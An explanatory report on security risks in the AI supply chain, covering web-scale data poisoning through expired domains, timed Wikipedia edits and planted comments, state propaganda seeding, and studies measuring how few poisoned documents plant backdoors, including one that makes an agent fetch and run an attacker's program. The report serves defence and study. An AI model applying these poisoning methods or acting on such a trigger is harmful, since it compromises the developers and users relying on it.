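# Security risks of outside data and pretrained models in AI development

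## What do AI developers take from outside?

An AI model gets its behaviour from examples. During training, a program reads huge numbers of texts or images and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output resembles the examples. Developers seldom make all the examples themselves, and many don't carry out the first and longest part of the training either. They copy text from the web, buy material from suppliers, download models that others have trained, and check the result against public tests. Security specialists call these people, files and programs the AI supply chain, by analogy with the suppliers behind a car or a phone. A fault or sabotage in one part of the chain can affect the finished product.

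### The steps of making a model

Training a language model starts with pretraining, a long process in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Most of that text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a foundation that copies public web pages and gives the copies away, publishes a new collection about once a month. The October 2026 collection holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about a trillion bytes).

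Large developers combine such collections with many other sources. European Union law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content, and the form comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form aims only at a "common minimal baseline", so Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives sizes as ranges, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and more than a billion images. The text came from Common Crawl, datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, publishers who sold licences, private suppliers, the company's own web crawler, users who allowed it, synthetic examples written by other AI models, and physical texts that the company acquired.

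In post-training, the next stage, developers shape how the model answers questions and follows or refuses instructions. The dataset is smaller and more deliberately chosen, typically prompts with good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how human annotators or automated systems mark answers according to a written scheme. The result depends on the scheme, who the annotators are, and the rule for settling disagreements. A developer who buys such examples usually sees only the finished file.

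Many developers skip pretraining. They download a model that somebody else has already trained, called a base model, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset they choose.

Finally, developers test the model on examples that they kept out of training. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cats. The test pictures resemble the training pictures but were not among them, so the score measures whether the model learned what a cat looks like or only memorised the photographs. Many developers write their own tests, but a customer who sees a score of 80% on a private test cannot tell whether a rival would have scored 70% or 90%. Public benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers that everyone can use, exist largely to make that comparison possible.

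### How much developers reuse, and why

Developers get most of these models and datasets from Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest model hub, a website where anyone can publish and download both. The hub now has over 3 million models and 1 million datasets, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. In a review of 2025, Hugging Face (2026) counted a little over 2 million models, 500,000 datasets and 13 million users. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so a hidden flaw in one of them would reach many users. About half the models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

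Developers also build new models from the ones they download. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is now the most common starting point. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report of August 2026, puts the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000. The gap probably comes from different definitions of a derivative, since Hugging Face's spring figure for Qwen also nearly doubled, from 113,000 to over 200,000, when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

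People also build on the derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models and their family trees, found that model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany models, get shorter over successive generations and rely more on templates and automatic text. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets.

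Developers use outside data and models because making their own is slow and expensive. ImageNet, for years the usual starting point for image recognition, contains over 14 million pictures, sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories. A team that wants to recognise crop diseases can save most of that labour by starting from ImageNet and adding its own photographs. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet also saves the computing cost. For text, no company could write 10 trillion tokens itself, and few could pay to train a model on that many.

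### "Poison in the Well"

The concern reached policy readers in June 2021, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *Poison in the Well*, a brief by its researcher Andrew Lohn. Lohn (2021) compared shared datasets, pretrained models and programming libraries (packages of ready-made code) to a public well, where poison reaches everyone who draws from it. He began with documented attacks on ordinary software. In 2018 a volunteer who had tired of maintaining Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, handed it to a stranger, who promptly altered it to steal Bitcoin. In at least 40 cases between 2017 and 2020, attackers put malicious packages on PyPI, the main distribution site for Python code, under names similar to those of popular packages, so that people who mistyped a name would install the wrong one.

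Lohn traced a hypothetical language application to its sources. Its developers used Hugging Face's library, to which almost a thousand people had contributed. That library depended on others from Google and Facebook. Microsoft's GitHub hosted much of the code, Amazon's servers delivered the pretrained models, and a Facebook service supplied data. Lohn thought the organisations were generally trustworthy, but he could not say the same of every contributor inside them. He concluded that a developer had virtually no way to find out who had shaped all the components.

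His evidence on data and pretrained models, unlike the software cases, consisted of laboratory demonstrations, including the first experiments that hid a backdoor in a model. He admitted that it was hard to know how serious the danger was in practice. Because of this uncertainty, he wanted government bodies to list the datasets, models and libraries that critical systems use most, keep a repository of known-good versions, and fund competitions for detecting tampered models. He also wanted the United States to keep its lead in making and distributing these resources, because he thought this made them more likely to be trustworthy. But by Hugging Face's count, Chinese models took 41% of downloads over the year to March 2026, more than those of any other country.

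Four years later, Sherman, writing for the Atlantic Council, another think tank, complained that policymakers kept focusing on one component at a time, training data around 2017 and model weights more recently. He counted seven data components that need protection, including test data, which Lohn had hardly discussed. More usefully, he argued that the standard tools of data security (access controls, encryption and monitoring) already deal with most of the risks, such as dataset theft, but do little against poisoned training data or a backdoor. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a file, but it doesn't help when the harmful example is in data the developer chose to use.

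### What can go wrong

Security specialists sort losses under three headings, and all three apply here.

Integrity means the data or model is what it should be and nobody has altered it. In Lohn's simplest example, a data collector who works for a foreign intelligence service relabels pictures of fighter jets as passenger jets. A model trained on those pictures will tend to mistake fighter jets for passenger jets.

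Compromised software can breach confidentiality by exposing its users' secrets. Early in 2026, attackers broke into the system that builds LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI models, and published an altered version. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, this version sent users' cloud passwords and access keys to the attackers.

Availability means that a source is still there, in the form the developer expects. Rai notes that United States export controls briefly cut off overseas access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and any foreign company that had built a product on it had to wait or find a substitute. Text collections also shrink, as publishers have been sending Common Crawl legal requests to leave their pages out, and the foundation now publishes the full list. A source can also change if a supplier revises how it cleans its data, and a developer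 who keeps no record of the earlier state may never notice.

Each kind of loss can come from an accident or an attack, and the damage may look the same. For example, a tired annotator and a spy can produce the same wrong label. Accidental errors usually occur regardless of what the developer checks, so a good test has a fair chance of revealing them. But an attacker can choose errors that matter only in one situation, which keeps the average score high. Attackers also exploit other people's accidents. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was an honest mistake by a handful of volunteers, yet when it became public it left at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites open to data theft. The export ban and the publishers' requests were deliberate but lawful, so a developer who plans only for accidents and attacks will have overlooked them.

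### A small company and the people it trusts

A hypothetical ten-person company sells landlords software that reads tenants' repair requests, decides which are urgent (a smell of gas, but not a dripping tap), and drafts replies. The company downloads a base model from a hub and fine-tunes it on a public dataset of 40,000 customer-service messages. It also sends a commercial supplier a few hundred real requests to imitate, and adds the supplier's 2,000 examples about housing repairs to the training data. It then tests the model on a public benchmark of customer-service questions and puts the score in its brochure.

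| What the company takes | Whom it trusts |
|---|---|
| The base model | The developer who trained it; the web authors, suppliers and annotators behind that developer's data; anyone who converted or retrained this copy before publishing it |
| The public dataset | The people who assembled it, and the people who wrote the messages in it |
| The bought examples | The supplier, its workers and subcontractors, and the makers of any AI model that they use to write examples |
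| The benchmark | The authors of the questions and of the answer key, and whoever publishes the current version |
| The software for downloading, training and testing | The authors of each library, and of every package on which those libraries depend |
| Delivery and storage | The hub, whoever controls the publishers' accounts on it, and the cloud company whose machines the company rents |

Software makes up the longest list of what AI developers take from outside. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together make up a typical AI system. These projects depend directly on 4,664 others, and the full chain contains 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

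The company could name the hub, the supplier and the cloud firm, and probably the base model's developer, but not most of the others. This problem is not limited to small firms. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's cyber security centre, GCSCC, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so the figure is a rough indication at best. Legal disclosure helps only a little. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reports finding 80 of the training summaries that EU law requires, and lists 46 more models that appear to need one but have none. The lab gave the Claude Opus 5 summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In that summary,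 Anthropic confirms that it obtained private datasets from third parties, but names none of the suppliers.

### Four separate choices behind "in-house"

One response to these risks is to do the work in-house. This involves at least four decisions: who collects the data, who curates it (selects, cleans and labels it), who stores it, and who trains the base model. German guidance advises developers to avoid other parties' data and models, which affects at least two of these decisions.

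In practice, developers mix the four. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 from scratch and filters its own data, but it gets much of that data from outsiders. The American research institute Ai2 publishes its training data along with its models and keeps the public copies on the servers of Hugging Face, which now reserves nearly two petabytes for it (Ai2, 2026). The American start-up Thinking Machines built its Tinker service entirely on models that other organisations had trained.

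The landlords' software company can store copies of the model and dataset for very little money, so that no one can withdraw or alter them later, though any harm already in the files stays there. It can also curate its 2,000 bought examples, which would take about a week of reading. That might expose a batch of wrong labels, but it wouldn't reveal anything about the base model's weights. If the company collected all its own examples, it would no longer depend on the supplier or the dataset's assemblers, but this would take much more work. Training its own base model would end its dependence on the model's developer, but the company would need text on a scale that only the web provides. Even a developer that runs its own crawler, as Anthropic does, collects pages that strangers wrote.

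## How can an outsider tamper with training data from the web?

An outsider can change what a model learns without breaking into the developer's computers, by altering a web page that the developer will later collect. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and for years they mostly studied what bad examples do once they are in a dataset. An attacker must also get them there, which means guessing which pages the developer will collect and getting the altered text or picture past the filters. Since 2023, researchers have measured how hard this is to do through expired web domains, Wikipedia articles and comment sections.

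### Expired domains

Many large image datasets are index datasets, which list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants the images has to download them from those addresses. Maintainers publish addresses because storing the images is expensive (a later dataset, LAION-5B, points to several hundred terabytes of them) and because distributing copies of other people's photographs raises copyright and privacy problems.

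The holder of a domain name pays a regular fee, and when the payments stop, anyone can register the name and put a different picture at the same address. A dataset that lists the address still pairs it with the old caption, so everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the new picture. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues named this split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), because the maintainer and the later user see different things at the same address.

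"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets for expired domains that were on sale. In 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought enough of these domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally easier targets. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

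The attack only affects people who download the dataset after an attacker buys the domain. To see how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each one with an error message. By a strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

They also tested whether swapping images alone would affect a model, since an attacker can't edit the captions. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose captions suited their purpose. The model they trained on this copy mislabelled a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

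This tampering works only if the person downloading doesn't check the files, and a check is easy to add. The maintainer computes a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, and publishes it beside the address. The download program computes the hash again and throws away any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the download tool that accounts for about three quarters of the traffic they saw.

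Published hashes help only people who check them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first version have no hashes.

Checking hashes also rejects many harmless changes. When a website shrinks, crops or recompresses a photograph, the new file fails the check just as a sabotaged one would. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of those pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep most of these, but they offer little protection because an attacker can design a picture to match one.

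A developer who downloaded the pictures early and kept them avoids this choice.

### Edits just before a Wikipedia snapshot

Text datasets more often come as snapshots, which are copies of content saved at one moment. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site. Instead, it publishes complete copies of the encyclopedia, twice a month for the English edition, and developers train on those.

Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but volunteers usually undo the damage within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to be there when the article is copied for a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues noticed that the copying process goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so an outsider can predict, usually to within about half an hour, when it will reach a given article. A false sentence added shortly before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer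 soon deletes it from the live page. The researchers called this frontrunning.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia articles would survive into the snapshot used for training. The researchers considered it unethical to test this with real edits, so they combined the errors in their predictions of when each article would be saved with 18 months of records showing how fast editors reverse changes. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They didn't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, but much less would be enough to do harm.

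Of 35 Wikipedia editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and in the worst case the estimate reached 25.3%. Smaller editions are quicker to copy, which makes the timing more predictable, and datasets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia. English datasets have come to rely on it less. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training collection from Ai2.

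One proposed defence is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for much longer. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect about 89.5% of articles. Another is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither defence would catch a change that looks correct to human readers, and articles that few people watch would still be at risk. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report adoption only for the hashes.

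These defences depend on an original to compare with or on editors who review changes. Common Crawl has neither.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let visitors write on their pages, and a crawler that copies an article often copies the comments below it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text from a comment section would end up in a training dataset. It assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the developer's plans and leaves comments in as many places as possible.

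A comment has to pass several obstacles, and Graf and colleagues measured each one.

- They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- In stored copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with their own, which averaged about 38 words. The program that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of these.
- They then ran the text through the filters that Ai2 used for Dolma 3. Rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Together that is 5.5%.

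Multiplying the three stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

In a separate experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. To get that many into the final dataset, an attacker must therefore try 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Because 96.6% of the pages have no comments, only about 6,500 attempts would involve posting anything, and the rest would take almost no effort.

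The real number of pages could be higher. Fewer than a quarter of the comment pages that Graf and colleagues examined allow posting without an account, and if the attacker could use only those, the number would rise to about 800,000. Spam protection that is invisible in a stored page would raise it further. To avoid harming live websites, the researchers tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the comment pages. They estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The number would also change with a different developer's filters.

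The filters missed the comments because they score whole pages, and a false comment under a decent article barely changes the score. Real comments got through not much more often than planted ones (7.2% versus 5.5%). In one test, a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed every filter. Having OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite its comments over several rounds didn't significantly increase the share that got through.

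Advertisements failed as a way to insert text into training data, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves pages before their scripts run, when nearly all the slots are still empty. The researchers then collected 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the scripts. Most advertisements loaded inside frames that browsers isolate from the rest of the page, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

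Another common step in preparing data is to have a language model rephrase messy web text in cleaner prose, which removes some kinds of poison but not others. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages with planted comments, text meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of cases. A trigger phrase, the input that sets off a backdoor, survived in 6.7%. But ordinary sentences claiming that one company is better than another kept their meaning in 65.3% of cases. Developers who rewrite their data should therefore worry more about plausible opinions than about odd strings of characters.

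### What the comments did to models

To find out whether such opinions influence a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained small language models of five sizes on web text mixed with planted comparisons that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in comparisons it hadn't seen, where a clean model scored between 52% and 55%. Finally, they gave every model instruction tuning, a form of post-training, on data with no planted text and measured again.

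The table gives the results when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens. Shifts are measured in percentage points from a clean model of the same size.

| Model size (number of weights) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
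| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The planted text moved every base model by about the same amount, but instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger ones. With 20 test comparisons per pair of companies, a shift of one or two points may be noise. When the comments had no question-and-answer labels, which makes them harder to spot, the effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning. Even that model is tiny by current standards, and nobody can tell from five small models whether the effect after tuning keeps shrinking as models get larger. Someone who builds on a base model without instruction tuning would get the full effect.

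Smaller amounts of planted text also worked. In the largest model, planting 0.001% of the tokens produced a shift of 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after. Graf and colleagues trained this model on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length they used. At the success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try more than 7 million pages to plant that many. The figure of 190,000 pages is for a backdoor, not for changing a model's opinions.

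Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before processing a page, or trust pages less if anyone can write on them. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. Removing comments would probably lose useful material, since some of the best answers to technical questions on the web are in discussion threads.

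### Real attempts to seed the web

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way. In a search that ended in 2022, they checked two datasets for pictures that had changed on domains that had also changed owners. The only match was a domain reseller who answered every request with an advertisement.

There is better evidence of people seeding the web with text. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. By November 2025 its roughly 90 sites had published more than 6 million articles, according to *Link by link* (2025) from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. The network mostly republishes other people's material. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the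 sources on the network's German site were Telegram channels.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the sites were meant for machines to read, because they were so awkward for people to use. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Poor web design is weak evidence of intent, but leaked documents from another Russian operation are more direct. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reviews 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and European sanctions. The firm planned a network of Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and sham think tanks. A plan for Germany claimed that 200,000 web pages already existed and set a target to "train" six AI platforms a month. The plan didn't name the websites, so outsiders can't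 check whether any developer collected them, and such firms have reason to exaggerate to their clients.

Russia isn't alone in this. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays to get chatbots to draw on them.

### Did it work?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

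*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed test from later that spring, reached a very different conclusion. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating them several times from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions about matters that only Pravda sites had covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own test was small and used only English questions.

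Later tests disagree just as widely. Centrum.cz's Czech report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* gives NDR's result as 2 citations of Pravda in 30 questions. But the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%. The Index had deliberately chosen topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press ignores. The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in these figures.

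The data void explanation is also less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker can create a void by inventing a story. In GDI's example, Russian sources falsely said their army had taken a Ukrainian town called Volnoye. Other outlets had no reason to report an event that hadn't happened, so a chatbot that searched for it found mainly the Russian version.

Almost none of these tests establish whether training data affected the answers. The chatbots could search the web while answering, so a link to a Pravda site is evidence that the search found the site, not that the model learned from it. GDI attributes its results to search. A developer can correct a bad search result right away by blocking the website, but may have to retrain a model to remove something it has learned.

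*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found Pravda material in Common Crawl, a source of training data, and signs that models had absorbed it. Many developers filter Common Crawl heavily, so the material may not have reached every model.

The strongest evidence that a government's text changes what models say concerns China's ordinary state media rather than covert sites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared CulturaX, an open training dataset made largely from Common Crawl, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part. That is about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. State media make up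 even more of the web text in some smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that their share of the Uyghur text in FineWeb, another widely used collection, was 17.8%.

Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, further pretraining on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web text had a similar but smaller effect. The experiment exaggerates what happens in normal training, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese and the articles were concentrated in one batch. The researchers think the influence on commercial models so far has been unintentional, a by-product of propaganda that governments wrote for people. They worry that governments will now try to influence models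 on purpose.

Some developers have started to filter out such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data and also filtered Russian text by topic. They knew of no earlier model with such a filter. But blocking websites by name catches only part of the material. In the Chinese case, just 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Similarly, when GDI blocked 191 sites from search, they almost vanished from Claude's results, but Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before.

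## How much tampered data does it take, and can it be cleaned out?

Until 2025, researchers usually measured a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. By that measure, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every weight, so a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 novels.

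But larger models also learn more from each example, which might make up for the extra clean text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew.

### 250 documents

The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on the recommended amount of text, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. In each run, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran every combination three times.

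Souly and colleagues made poisoned documents from ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish, a behaviour they chose because they could measure it right after pretraining. They had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly damaged.

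With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful attack used

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

or about three novels. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the largest. The share fell more than twentyfold, and the backdoor worked just as well.

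Souly and colleagues did not test any number of documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. They also did not vary the length of the documents, so it is unclear whether an attacker needs 250 documents of any length or 420,000 tokens in total. The difference matters for attacks through comment sections, because 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments of the length Graf and colleagues tested.

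### Number or share?

Souly and colleagues found the same result for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its original training and continued training it on data that included examples of this switch. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and their share made little difference.

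The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. They then fitted a formula to the attack success rate, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Other formulas might fit the same data, but any of them would have to depend very little on *n*. The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the switch to German whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

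Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. But the threshold varies between behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model with 4 billion weights secretly call other programs. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

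Some attacks do depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a particular person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples did not help when the clean data doubled too. In another case, attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the preference data (the marked pairs of answers used in post-training) failed to plant a general backdoor.

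Triggers probably explain part of the disagreement. Clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so even a large number of them does little to make the model unlearn its response to it. An attack without a trigger tries to change the model's ordinary answers, and every clean example counteracts that change. The preference-data result doesn't fit this explanation, since that attack used a trigger. For the common case of a backdoor in web text or fine-tuning examples, though, the evidence favours the view that the number of tampered examples matters more than their share of the dataset, so a developer can't rely on a large dataset for protection.

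### A backdoor that runs commands

Gibberish output does limited harm, and Souly and colleagues mostly measured it in models that hadn't been through post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and tracked it through to a finished product.

Researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, here by writing computer commands. This post-training used only clean data: worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then practice on command-line tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so a single backdoor could serve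 many purposes.

Hu and colleagues tested two triggers. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on Anthropic's machines without further action by the attacker.

They also compared two kinds of poison. The first was sample conversations in which an agent encounters the trigger and replies with the command. The second was ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that mentioned as a fact that the trigger calls for the command. For the largest model and the natural trigger, the final success rate was 92.7% with the documents and 3.2% with the conversations. The table gives the results for the documents after all post-training.

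| Model size (number of weights) | Natural trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The main measure counts a test question as a success for the attacker if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 tries. This makes rare events look common. An agent that issues the command 2% of the time, for example, has about a 48% chance (1 − 0.98³²) of issuing it at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that an agent in use meets the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent that thousands of people use, but the single-try figures are more relevant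 to someone who runs it once.

Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The three models with 1.7 billion weights, trained in the same way with different random starting points, ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the natural trigger.

The natural trigger's advantage may come partly from the test questions. Questions with a file path asked the agent to set up a machine, and downloading and running a script is a normal way to do that. Questions with the rare trigger asked for unrelated jobs, such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloads. The backdoor therefore had to push the agent much further from its usual behaviour when the rare trigger was used.

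An ordinary evaluation would have missed the backdoor, because agents almost never issued the command without the trigger and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on capability tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest size after pretraining).

### How the two experiments compare

The 0.1% in Hu's main experiment is 100 million tokens, about 240 times what Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts, using the rare trigger and one run for each amount.

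| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Command in 20.0% of tests, after post-training |
| Same | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
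| Same | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

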